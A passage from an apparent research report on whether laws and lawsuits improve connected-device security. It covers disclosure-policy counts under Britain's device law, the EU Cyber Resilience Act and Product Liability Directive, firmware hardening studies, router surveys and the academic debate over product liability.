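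A stricter test gives better evidence. Since 2020 the researchers have also checked whether a policy tells people when to expect a response, as the British law requires. In 2025, 27.70% of makers passed. The counts below for 2023 and 2024 come from Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*:

| Year | Makers checked | Policy with response times | Policy without response times | No policy |
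|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 446 | 42 | 65 | 339 |
| 2024 | 458 | 97 | 66 | 295 |
| 2025 | 491 | 136 | 63 | 292 |

The number of makers whose policies state response times more than tripled in two years, while the number whose policies omit them hardly changed. All of the net growth was therefore in the kind of policy that Britain requires. If companies had been following a general trend toward openness, many of the new policies would probably have left out response times, as most did in 2023. Some of the new policies mention the British law by name. Panesar and colleagues think that the audio company Devialet and the barbecue maker Weber adopted theirs because of laws like it.

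Other governments' rules may also have contributed. Australia has applied matching requirements since March 2026, and companies selling in Europe already knew that EU rules were coming. But of these laws, only Britain's was in force in 2024, when the number of companies with response times more than doubled.

The researchers also check the makers of popular products at particular retailers. The table shows how many of those makers had a disclosure policy of any kind:

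| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| European Union | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In the year the law took effect, the British share rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States. The larger British rise is consistent with the law having had an effect, but the British sample also grew from 41 entries to 75 that year.

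The American share then jumped by 32 points in 2025, without any similar federal law. Part of that jump came from the researchers' new limit of 15 makers per retailer. They had counted 29 at Walmart and 23 at Best Buy the year before, so the limit probably excluded less popular brands. At Target, where they had counted only 12, the share rose from 67% to 73%. But the limit does not explain the improvement in the EU. The combined share for the three retailers there that had fewer than 15 makers in 2024 rose from 61% to 80%.

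American and European shops are an imperfect comparison group because they sell many of the same brands as British shops. A company that writes a policy for Britain puts it on a website that everyone can read. If the law works, it should raise the figures in all three places, so comparing them will understate its effect.

In 2025, all 15 of the makers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with only 9 of 15 at Amazon UK. A chain that chooses its own stock can turn away a supplier, whereas an online marketplace lists products from thousands of sellers. Large fines also don't deter companies that regulators cannot find. At Walmart's online store in the United States, the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and a device from a brand whose own website sold trousers.

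Business customers and publicity can also get makers to accept security reports. In a separate group of companies that sell connected devices to businesses, 44 of 48 had a disclosure policy in 2025, though the British law covers only consumer products. Business customers often ask about security before they buy. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) found that 65 of 75 smart home companies had a security contact, up from 54 a year earlier, and several confirmed that they had added one after the magazine published its first survey. The number with a full disclosure policy stayed at 51, so publicity apparently did not persuade more companies to commit to a process.

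### What a policy is worth

A company can publish a policy and then neglect it. HackerOne, which handles flaw reports for companies, publishes how often each client responds within the times HackerOne recommends. According to Panesar and colleagues, Weber met those times for 33% of reports and the exercise company Peloton for 11%. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Qardio, which made heart monitors, passed the stricter test in 2025 even though it had apparently stopped shipping products in late 2024.

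A well-run policy helps a company learn about flaws, but it does not make a device secure. Xiongmai, whose parts were in many of the devices that Mirai hijacked, now passes the stricter test. ASUS and D-Link fail it because their policies give no response times, although both are under FTC orders to run security programs.

The counts also involve some judgment. Consumer Reports listed TP-Link, Aqara, Ecobee and Belkin as having no formal policy in July 2025, but Copper Horse found that all four passed its stricter test that year. The companies may have published policies in between, or the two organizations may have applied different standards.

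The British law has therefore probably changed what companies publish and what the big shops stock. Determining whether the devices themselves are more secure requires other evidence, such as independent security ratings.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, goes much further than the British law. It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, with exceptions for products such as medical devices and cars that have their own rules. Makers will have to design their products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to put the CE mark on each product to declare that it meets EU requirements.

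These duties apply from December 11, 2027. Regulators will be able to fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its global turnover, whichever is higher (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). They can also take a product off the market.

One duty started earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The separate duty to accept reports from researchers starts in 2027. Panesar and colleagues consulted several experts, including people who had worked on the technical standards, and found that they had no shared view of what the Act expects.

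They also criticized the draft standard on vulnerability handling because it would let a company use an ordinary customer service address for security reports, which they say has historically been "disastrous" for researchers. If that wording stays, a company could meet the standard even when the staff reading those reports can't recognize a serious flaw.

Panesar and colleagues calculate that, at the 2025 rate of growth, every maker would have a disclosure policy by about 2040. They expect the Act to bring that date forward, because companies without a policy will no longer be able to sell legally anywhere in the EU.

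### The new Product Liability Directive

The British law and the Cyber Resilience Act both rely on regulators. The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead gives injured people a stronger claim of their own. It replaces a 1985 directive and is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. As before, a claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

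The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider security requirements that affect safety.

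The directive also covers flaws that appear after the sale. If a manufacturer controlled the software and failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, it cannot escape liability by showing that the product was not defective when sold. This is close to the duty to patch that Butler proposed for the United States.

Claimants often cannot see the code or internal emails that would prove their case. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already get this kind of access through discovery, but many European claimants have not had it.

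The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the product is defective and the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In a case so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

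### What buyers expect of a device maker

The old European test already included the safety that people are "entitled to expect", a standard that resembles the American consumer-expectations test. Butler doubted that buyers have such expectations of software, but Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Up to (Reasonable) Consumer Expectations* that people have views about what a company should do once someone discovers a flaw.

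They surveyed 862 people in 30 countries in August 2022. Each participant read seven short stories about Alex, who learns from the news that a connected device has a security or privacy problem. The stories varied the device, the danger, the manufacturer's response and what Alex did next. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely a real manufacturer was to respond that way, and how appropriate the response was. The average ratings for security flaws were:

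| Manufacturer's response | How likely | How appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the device | 4.84 | 5.76 |
| Releasing a patch | 5.70 | 5.34 |
| Informing users of the risk | 4.87 | About 4.1 |
| Not responding | 4.05 | 2.05 |

People saw a patch as both likely and appropriate. They considered a recall slightly more appropriate but doubted they would get one. They viewed silence very negatively but thought it was about as likely as not.

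The gap between the two columns matters for the legal test. Kustosch and colleagues link "reasonable" expectations mainly to what people think manufacturers will do. But if courts used that measure, an industry that never fixed its products could lower the standard, because customers would stop expecting fixes. The word "entitled" fits better with what companies ought to do. On either reading, the results support a claim against a manufacturer that ignores a known vulnerability.

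The survey's findings are less useful for a device that was insecure from the start, because the stories concerned only the company's response after the flaw became known. The participants were mostly young and Western, and did not represent any country's population. The researchers knew of no court that had used survey evidence to decide what consumers expect of a product's security.

### Using one European law to win under the other

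An invented example shows how the two EU laws could work together. A company sells a connected oven in 2028. A year later, researchers disclose a flaw that lets outsiders switch it on, and the company releases no patch. In 2030 a hacker turns the oven to full heat while the owner is away, starting a fire that causes €40,000 of damage to her kitchen.

The Cyber Resilience Act required the company to fix the flaw. If the owner proves that the company did not, she can ask the court to presume that the oven was defective. The court could also presume that the flaw caused the damage, because a fire is a typical result of an oven that strangers can switch on. The hacker's crime does not reduce what the company owes her, which removes an obstacle that has defeated many American claims.

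The company could still win by showing that the fire started in the kitchen's wiring. If it had released a patch and the owner had carelessly failed to install it, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation. The company might also argue that the Act's security requirements exist to protect data and networks, and that breaking them therefore creates no presumption about a kitchen fire. The Act's preamble treats the two laws as complementary, which favors the owner, but no court has decided the point.

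A breach of the Act helps a claimant only if it relates to the damage. An oven maker that gave no address for reporting security flaws would also be breaking the Act, but if nobody had tried to report the flaw, that breach would have little to do with the fire.

The directive also starts a year before the Act's main duties, so owners of devices sold in 2027 will have fewer security requirements to rely on. The EU's narrower requirements for internet-connected radio equipment, which have applied since August 2025, partly fill this gap.

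### Losses that remain uncovered

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that doctors recognize | Yes |
| Damage to a home or private belongings | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted private files | Yes |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
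| A company's lost sales | No |
| Loss of privacy alone | No |
| Paying too much for an insecure product | No |

Few of the plaintiffs in the American cases would have gained much from these rules. The directive would not have covered the Jeep owners' claim that they had overpaid, or the cost of repairing a Kia owner's car. A family whose child heard a stranger through a Ring camera could claim only if the child developed a recognized psychological condition. A business that a botnet knocked offline would get nothing, so the directive does not settle Nash's question about strangers. Contract law or data protection law may cover some of these losses, but the directive's presumptions would not apply.

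The new rule on files extends liability by counting the loss of family photographs to an attacker as damage, even if the hard drive still works. The directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, which had excluded many small claims over cheap devices.

### National laws and Britain's next step

The EU directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive. They have to sue under the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. Products sold before the deadline stay under the old rules in every member state, so most devices now in European homes will never be subject to the new ones.

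The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the main product liability statute dates from 1987 and does not make clear whether it covers software. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on extending that statute to software and AI systems. Three weeks later, in one bullet point of a 166-page budget document, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", according to Martin.

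It followed a 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover that cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A parliamentary committee had already named software companies' lack of liability as one of the most pressing economic security risks. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has lobbied against such liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation. Even if Britain copied the EU directive word for word, the new rules would not cover most of the loss from an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, because businesses bore most of that loss.

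## Whether connected devices have become more secure

People who test connected devices or analyze their software have found little overall improvement in security, although some specific faults have become rarer. Disclosure policies have become much more common, but they are weaker evidence of security than these tests and analyses.

### A decade of consumer tests

*Time Will Tell* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) analyzed tests of 428 internet-connected cameras, printers and smart speakers from 23 makers. The results came from a European consumer association that tests popular products for its members and asked to stay anonymous.

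The testers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a device has a unique default password. There are 213 questions, with a separate list for each type of device. Experts give the more important questions more weight, and the weighted answers produce a security and privacy rating of up to 10.

Vetrivel and colleagues looked for trends using the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of devices and counts how often the newer one scores higher. If newer devices score lower about as often as they score higher, there is no trend.

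| Device | Makers | Models released | Average rating | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 14 | 2016–2024 | 7.9 | None |
| Printers | 6 | 2014–2023 | 6.0 | Falling |
| Smart speakers | 3 | 2019–2023 | 4.4 | None, but with only 13 models |

Only three of the 23 makers improved. Another 12 stayed about the same, and the ratings of the other eight rose and fell without a clear direction. Nine of the camera makers had little room to improve on this test because their ratings started high and stayed high, averaging 8.3.

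The ratings stayed steady even though makers often added a feature to one model and dropped it from the next. Only two of the 14 camera makers offered automatic updates on every model, and eight offered them on some models but not others, in no consistent order. Four of the six printer makers used an unencrypted connection by default for the administrator's settings on most of their models, even though they supported an encrypted one.

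Vetrivel and colleagues suggest that different product teams may have different priorities, or that features depend on the software kits that chip suppliers provide. Either would weaken the effect of a lawsuit. A company may fix the product it was sued over while another of its teams repeats the mistake.

Some faults became rarer. Five camera makers stopped letting anyone with physical access to the camera reset its password, and four closed unnecessary network ports left open on earlier models.

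### Price, experience and nationality

Vetrivel and colleagues also examined which devices passed the largest share of tests. Price made no significant difference once they accounted for the manufacturer. Devices from older companies and from companies with more models in the sample did better, but the company's number of employees did not matter.

Devices from US-based companies did best. A device from a Japanese company had 33% lower odds of a good result than a comparable American one. For example, if the American device passed 60% of its tests, the Japanese device would pass about 50%.

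One explanation Vetrivel and colleagues offer is that American companies face stricter enforcement and more class actions. This is the study's most direct support for the idea that liability improved security, but it is weak. American law also applies to foreign companies that sell in the United States, although suing a foreign parent can be harder, as the insurers found with Hyundai and Kia. The sample included only one Dutch and one Swedish maker, and the researchers note that manufacturing practices or company culture could also explain the difference.

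### Protections that a maker can switch on

Other researchers examine firmware, which many makers post on their websites. They look for compile-time hardening, protections that developers can switch on when they compile source code into a program the device can run.

Most of these protections make one common kind of mistake harder to exploit. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data, such as a username. If it doesn't check the length, a longer entry spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker can use the overflow to run code on the device. The main protections work in different ways:

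- A stack canary is a special value stored near that memory. The program checks it later and stops if it has changed.
- A non-executable stack prevents the processor from running code that an attacker has placed in an area meant for data.
- Position-independent code lets the device load a program at a random address, so attackers don't know where to find the instructions they want to reuse.
- Relocation read-only locks a table that the program uses to find shared functions, so that attackers can't redirect it.

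These protections can help even against undiscovered flaws. They have been available in free tools since about 2005, and desktop systems normally use them. Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* (2019) described them as easy to turn on. A maker that leaves them out has usually skipped an easy precaution, so it is more likely to have skipped harder ones too.

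### What researchers found in the firmware

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a small nonprofit, examined 4,956 firmware versions from 22 makers, dating from 2003 to early 2019. *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (Schneier, 2019) reports that the lab found no maker with a positive trend, and that updates were more likely to remove protections than to add them. For example, Decipher reports that a 2017 update to a line of Ubiquiti wireless access points reduced the share of programs with stack canaries, one such protection, from about 70% to almost none. The lab's lead engineer, Parker Thompson, thought developers might switch off a protection when a new component won't work with it.

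Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022), in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, collected 18,020 firmware images from 38 vendors and managed to unpack 10,685 of them. They compared the programs inside with those in Debian, a version of Linux for desktop computers:

| Protection | Programs in devices | Desktop programs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 85.3% |
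| Relocation read-only | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| Position-independent code | 11.6% | 94.0% |

Two makers of storage devices, QNAP and Synology, account for most of the 29.7% for stack canaries. Without them, the figure is about 3%.

The non-executable stack was the one clear success. Its use rose from almost nothing before 2010 to nearly 100% in the most recent firmware. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer versions of Linux, which support it better. Makers therefore got this protection largely by updating their operating system, without needing a law or lawsuit to force them.

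The other protections showed no lasting improvement. Among 699 products for which the researchers had several firmware versions, stack canaries became more common in 83 and less common in 121 between the first version and the last.

Old tools are part of the reason. Where Yu and colleagues could identify the tool that a maker had used to build its firmware, the version was on average five years old, and many early versions did not support the protections. Makers also reuse finished programs across products and share them with other companies, so one unprotected program can end up in many devices. The protections also have a drawback, since test programs on a small computer ran 10.9% slower and took up 17.3% more storage with all of them switched on.

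### Two surveys of home routers

Germany's Fraunhofer Institute surveyed routers from seven brands in 2020 and again in 2022. The figures come from Weidenbach and vom Dorp (2020), in *Home Router Security Report 2020*, and vom Dorp and Helmke (2022), in *Home Router Security Report 2022*:

| | March 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Routers surveyed | 127 | 122 |
| No update in the past year | 46 (36%) | 27 (22%) |
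| Average time since the last update | 378 days | 230 days |
| Login details built into the firmware | 50 (39%) | 21 (17%) |
| Built-in password that is easy to guess | 16 (13%) | 12 (10%) |

Built-in login details are dangerous because they are the same on every unit of a model. The number of routers with them fell by more than half in two years, but most of the routers that still had them used an easily guessed password, such as "admin" or "root". The use of hardening was about the same in both surveys.

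Vom Dorp and Helmke think the drop in built-in logins may be a reaction to a European standard whose first requirement bans universal default passwords. California's password law had also taken effect in January 2020, and the Mirai botnet had made the danger of default passwords widely known. None of these pressures concerned stack canaries, which may be why password security improved but hardening did not.

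Some of the apparent improvement in updates may have come from makers removing old models from their websites before the second survey. Both surveys also left out routers supplied by internet providers. One manufacturer complained that this excluded more than half of the German market.

Later studies examined other products, so they can't show whether these trends continued, but they give no sign of a major improvement. In Forescout's *State of OT/IoT Routers in the Software Supply Chain*, 31% of programs had stack canaries, close to the figure from Yu and colleagues. Forescout sells security products, so it benefits from customers' worry about such results. *SoK* (2024), an academic study of firmware for small Arm processors, found a stack canary in only one of 1,797 samples. *AutoFirm* (2024) examined 6,901 firmware images and found that makers rarely replaced outdated software components,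 so vulnerable versions stayed in use for years.

### What these measures miss

A device can have every hardening feature and still be easy to hack. The Mirai malware logged in with factory passwords, which hardening features such as stack canaries would not have stopped. One reader of Schneier's article recalled a company that employed someone just to promote these features. Measured by these features alone, the company's security would have depended on his success, regardless of what dozens of colleagues achieved on passwords, encryption and updates.

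Counting known vulnerabilities has a similar weakness. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) found very few known vulnerabilities per firmware image from Xiongmai, whose parts were in many of the devices that Mirai hijacked. The study counted flaws in components from outside suppliers, so it would have missed a bad default password. Such counts can also be too high, because a maker may fix a flaw without changing the component's version number. One router maker told vom Dorp and Helmke that at least 84% of the Linux flaws they had matched to its devices did not apply, but they could not check this.

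The date of a router's last update is a poor guide to what the update fixed. In 2020, 81 of the 127 routers had received an update within the previous year, but more than a third ran a Linux version no newer than one that received its last security fix in 2011.

Most of these studies examine products on sale or firmware that makers offer for download, but many people use much older devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a Japanese service that checks home networks, identified 106 models with security risks. Makers no longer supported 42 of them, which had gone on sale between 2007 and 2016.

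The phone apps that control devices can also outlive their makers' support. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,500 Android apps that had disappeared from Google's store or had gone at least two years without an update, and found security risks in 73.6% of them. In one scenario, a company lets its web address expire, a criminal registers it, and the app then sends the criminal data about when the device's owner is at home. The percentage is less certain than it looks, because about a third of the apps in a sample the researchers checked did not control connected devices.

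Malware has taken more than two years on average to start using a published device flaw, so a patch released within a year would usually be early enough if owners installed it. Getting owners to install patches may therefore matter more than releasing them sooner.

Infections are closer to the harm, but few consistent counts exist. Japan has a national project that warns owners of infected devices, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported 60 to 598 cases a day to internet providers in 2019. Eto (2025), in a presentation on the project's device surveys, gave a peak of 1,011 suspected Mirai infections a day in April 2025. The two counts may cover different networks, and the later one can include the same device twice. They therefore don't prove that infections rose, but they give no reason to think Mirai has disappeared.

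### No comparable record for cars

Nobody appears to have published a similar independent series for cars. A researcher can download a router's firmware for free, but a car has dozens of control units, and carmakers usually deliver the software for these units through dealers or directly to the vehicle. The closest equivalents each cover a single problem. ADAC's tests show that newer cars resist relay attacks better, and American insurance data show how often thieves steal particular models.

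Security companies publish yearly counts of car hacks, but these are a poor measure of security. The totals depend on what the company counts as an incident and how much the press reports, and the company may sell protection against the hacks it counts. Counts for other devices have the same problem. Vetrivel and colleagues cite an industry figure that printers were 68% more likely to be the source of a threat or breach in 2023 than in 2016. Printers may have become less secure, or companies may have investigated them more carefully.

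### What flat trends reveal about liability

Newer models did not score clearly better by 2024, eight years after Mirai and the FTC's settlement with ASUS. This is good evidence that the threat of liability did not strongly influence device makers.

Liability may still have had a weaker effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without the threat of lawsuits. Suppose pressure to cut costs would have reduced the average camera rating from 8 to 7, but fear of lawsuits kept it at 8. The trend would be flat even though liability had worked. Printer ratings did fall, so camera ratings could plausibly have fallen too.

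Makers of insecure devices seldom had to pay anyone under the liability law of those years, so the trends are also weak evidence of how makers would respond to a law under which victims regularly won.

It would be more informative to compare makers that faced legal action with those that did not, and the 2020 router survey allows a rough comparison because it names brands. ASUS, which had been under an FTC order for almost four years, was the only brand with no built-in login details in its firmware, and it had updated all its models within the previous year and a half. The FTC had accused ASUS of poor default passwords and a faulty update tool, so these results are consistent with the order having worked. But Netgear and the German maker AVM had kept their models similarly up to date without an order, and there is no comparable survey from before 2016 to show whether ASUS had improved. D-Link,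 eight months after its own settlement, used the fewest hardening features of the seven brands surveyed.

The newer studies cannot show whether liability improved security, because vom Dorp and Helmke replaced the brand names with letters in 2022, and Vetrivel and colleagues had agreed not to identify any makers. With the names, researchers could check whether the three makers that improved had faced lawsuits or enforcement orders beforehand.

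## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares what each company changed with the lawsuit, order or rule that might have caused it.

| Case | Harm | Who could sue or act | What companies paid | What changed | Before or after the legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep hack, 2015 | None outside a demonstration | Owners, NHTSA | Nothing to owners | Patch, then a recall | Patch before; recall after NHTSA asked, but before owners sued |
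| Hyundai and Kia thefts, from 2021 | Many thousands of thefts, some deaths | Owners, insurers, cities, states | Up to $149.5 million to drivers, plus undisclosed sums to cities | Immobilizers, a software update, an ignition protector | Immobilizers mostly before; update after owners sued; protector for all after states investigated |
| St. Jude pacemakers, 2016 | No known hacks | FDA; federal law blocked most patients | Nothing known to patients | New transmitter and pacemaker software | Transmitter software before the FDA's warning letter; pacemaker software after |
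| Illumina sequencers, 2025 | Government allegedly misled as a buyer | Justice Department, a whistleblower | $9.8 million | Nothing announced | Not applicable |
| TRENDnet cameras, 2013 | Strangers could watch nearly 700 cameras | FTC | Nothing | Patch | Before the settlement |
| ASUS routers, 2016 | Hackers in more than 12,900 drives | FTC | Nothing | Security program, update notices | Required by the order |
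| D-Link cameras and routers, 2019 | None alleged | FTC | Nothing | Security program, automatic updates | Required by the order |
| Ring cameras, 2023 | About 55,000 accounts hacked | FTC, customers | $5.8 million | Compulsory second login step | Two months after customers sued, three years before the FTC's order |
| Mirai botnet, 2016 | Websites knocked offline | Victims, in theory | Nothing known | Recall of some Xiongmai cameras | No known suit against a maker |
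| UN Regulation 155 | No incident needed | Approval authorities | Nothing | Certified security systems; some old models withdrawn | As the EU deadlines approached |
| British device law | No incident needed | Product regulator | No known fines | More disclosure policies with response times | Biggest rise in 2024, when the law took effect |

Three of these changes would probably not have happened when they did without legal pressure: the wider offer of the ignition protector, the withdrawal of old car models in Europe, and the response times in disclosure policies. None of the three came from a private product liability suit.

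### Conditions for a strong effect

Private plaintiffs need a loss they can measure. Hyundai and Kia owners had stolen cars and repair bills, and they reached a settlement in about a year, whereas the Jeep owners had only a claim that they had overpaid. Mirai's victims also had measurable losses, but no device maker is known to have paid them. Their losses were mostly financial, and the attack traffic came from many companies' devices. A measurable loss therefore helps only if the law compensates that kind of loss and the victim can trace it to a particular maker. Regulators can act without such a loss, as NHTSA did with the Jeep.

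A case is also stronger if rivals already use a cheap fix. Nearly all rival models had immobilizers, as did Hyundai and Kia's own cars in Canada, so nobody could call the safer design impractical. But rivals were already using immobilizers in 2011, when thefts of the two brands were still at ordinary levels, and the threat of liability did not persuade the companies to add them then. The argument is weaker for stack canaries and similar protections in router software, because most device makers still leave them out even though they are free. A known fix makes a case easier to win after someone has been hurt, but it is not grounds for a case by itself. The fix does not have to be cheap either, since the states obtained an ignition repair that could cost more than $500 million.

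Someone must also be able to afford the lawsuit, which favors insurers and class actions over single owners. But the Jeep classes lost despite having more than 220,000 members, and the insurers' billion-dollar claim has not led to any known repair. Plenty of lawyers are willing to sue carmakers. According to Law360's *Motor Vehicles Lead Product Liability Litigation, Report Says*, vehicle cases made up half of the product liability suits filed in 2025, excluding mass cases that federal courts combine before one judge. Yet Fichtner and Strader found only two cases over the hacking of connected devices.

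Liability works only against a defendant that has money and is within a court's reach. Hyundai and Kia have American subsidiaries, while the seller of an unbranded camera on an online marketplace may have no office or assets in the United States. American botnet victims would have struggled to sue Xiongmai in China, but the company now publishes a disclosure policy with response times, as British law requires. One likely reason is that importers and shops, which British officials can reach, don't want products they cannot legally sell. ASUS, by contrast, is solvent and under an FTC order, but attackers have still taken over thousands of its routers.

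Regulators who can block sales don't have to wait for a victim or prove a loss. Volkswagen stopped selling the Up in Europe because redesigning it to comply would have cost too much, and no plaintiff had to show that anyone had hacked one. This power has not ended keyless theft, though. Most of the recent models ADAC tested still failed its relay test, which Regulation 155 does not require them to pass. The power to block sales seems to work best when a rule names something that an official, or even a shop, can check.

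These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and many are known only because they made the news. Research on other products provides broader evidence, particularly on whether lawsuits add much where regulators are already active.

### Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that product liability probably does more harm than good for many widely sold products. Companies have reasons to be careful even without it, because customers avoid products that hurt people and regulators set safety standards. Liability should get credit only for the safety it adds beyond that. The two sides together also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

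They relied mainly on studies of three products for which liability had grown quickly:

| Product | Growth in liability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before |
| Cars | More court cases about crash protection, 1950–1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | From about 2 suits a year in 1978–1980 to 217 in 1985–1987 | Vaccine essentially unchanged |

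John Graham's 1991 car study is the closest to the cases in this report. Graham used regression to look for a link between road deaths and the yearly number of reported court cases over how well cars protect people in a crash. More court cases went with slightly more deaths, but the link could easily have been due to chance.

Graham also examined five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, the roll bar of an earlier Jeep, and airbags and seat belts. Liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of these cases, because other pressures would eventually have produced it. Manufacturers mainly responded to regulators and worried about their reputation. Ford modified older Pintos that the new fuel tank standard did not cover, even though plaintiffs might have treated the repair as an admission of guilt.

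### Goldberg and Zipursky's reply

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, read Graham's study differently. Graham had concluded that liability contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes sped them up. Goldberg and Zipursky also considered the study's statistics crude, because the number of reported cases is a poor measure of the legal pressure on a company, and because the study counted deaths but not injuries.

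The two readings are compatible, because a lawsuit can prevent a great deal of harm by speeding up a repair that would have happened anyway. Hyundai and Kia might eventually have offered the ignition protector to every owner without the states' investigation, but cars were being stolen in the meantime.

Goldberg and Zipursky also had broader objections. They argued that Polinsky and Shavell demanded strong statistical proof that liability improves safety, but accepted a few anecdotes as evidence that markets do, and said little about the weaknesses of regulators. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. A plane has to stay in the air to be of any use, so its maker would try to prevent crashes even if nobody could sue. And if lawsuits and regulation serve the same purpose, that is as much a reason to cut back regulation as to abolish lawsuits.

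In a 1983 study, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large companies and found that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave designers no clear direction. The security cases also give designers no clear direction, because no court decided whether the Jeeps, or the cars without immobilizers, were defective. An engineer who read the Jeep rulings would learn what evidence plaintiffs need, but not whether a car must have a secure gateway.

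Polinsky and Shavell's argument fits the Jeep case much better than the Hyundai and Kia thefts. Jeep's manufacturer faced pressure from a regulator and bad publicity within days, before the lawsuit. In the Hyundai and Kia case, NHTSA declined to order a recall, so more of the pressure came from lawsuits and state investigations, and legal pressure had a clearer effect.

Polinsky and Shavell's premises mostly fail for cameras and routers. Buyers cannot see how secure a device is, and for most of the period no American regulator checked before it went on sale. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, because people who were never its customers cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. Botnet victims are such strangers, so they have one of the best claims even under the skeptics' reasoning, but American law gives them almost no remedy.

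### What newer studies found

Later work on small aircraft supports the skeptics but identifies a different cause. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that rising liability costs had cut sales of new planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They estimated that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Similarly, if liability made new routers much more expensive, owners might keep the unsupported models that botnet operators prefer.

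*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studied a 1994 law that freed manufacturers from liability for small planes once they turned 18. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when liability ended, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), written by one of the researchers. The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the improvement had to come from owners and pilots, who apparently took more care when they could no longer sue. Pilots can do far more to prevent a crash than camera owners can to prevent a hack, though camera owners decide whether to install many patches.

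Research on medical devices is more favorable to liability. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA stopped reviewing certain low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, before sale. Makers of these devices could often cite the FDA's clearance as a defense in court. Without the review they lost that defense, so they faced less regulation but more exposure to lawsuits.

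Rogers compared the change in injuries from these devices with the change for similar devices whose rules had stayed the same. Hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison group. The chance that a device type had at least one new patent emphasizing safety roughly doubled.

The details support two of the conditions. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, as one would expect if a defendant's ability to pay matters, since small companies can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. Safety also improved more for older types of device, whose ways of failing were better understood. This resembles the security cases, where an accepted fix helps. When the FDA lifted its review of another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had already lost the legal defense, safety did not change. This makes it more likely that liability, rather than lighter regulation,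 explains the earlier improvement.

These were simple products that physically injured people, so the result is weak evidence about a camera that leaks video. Most of the injury counts also aren't adjusted for how often hospitals used each device, although the pattern held for the 15 device types where Rogers could make that adjustment.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) examines the opposite change, a reduction in liability. After the *Riegel* ruling shielded makers of approved medical devices, approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones. Companies seem to notice changes in their legal risk, though this does not show whether patients were worse off.

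*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Its other product lines did not suffer, and applications recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation appeared safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems. This study also lacked data on how often doctors used the devices.

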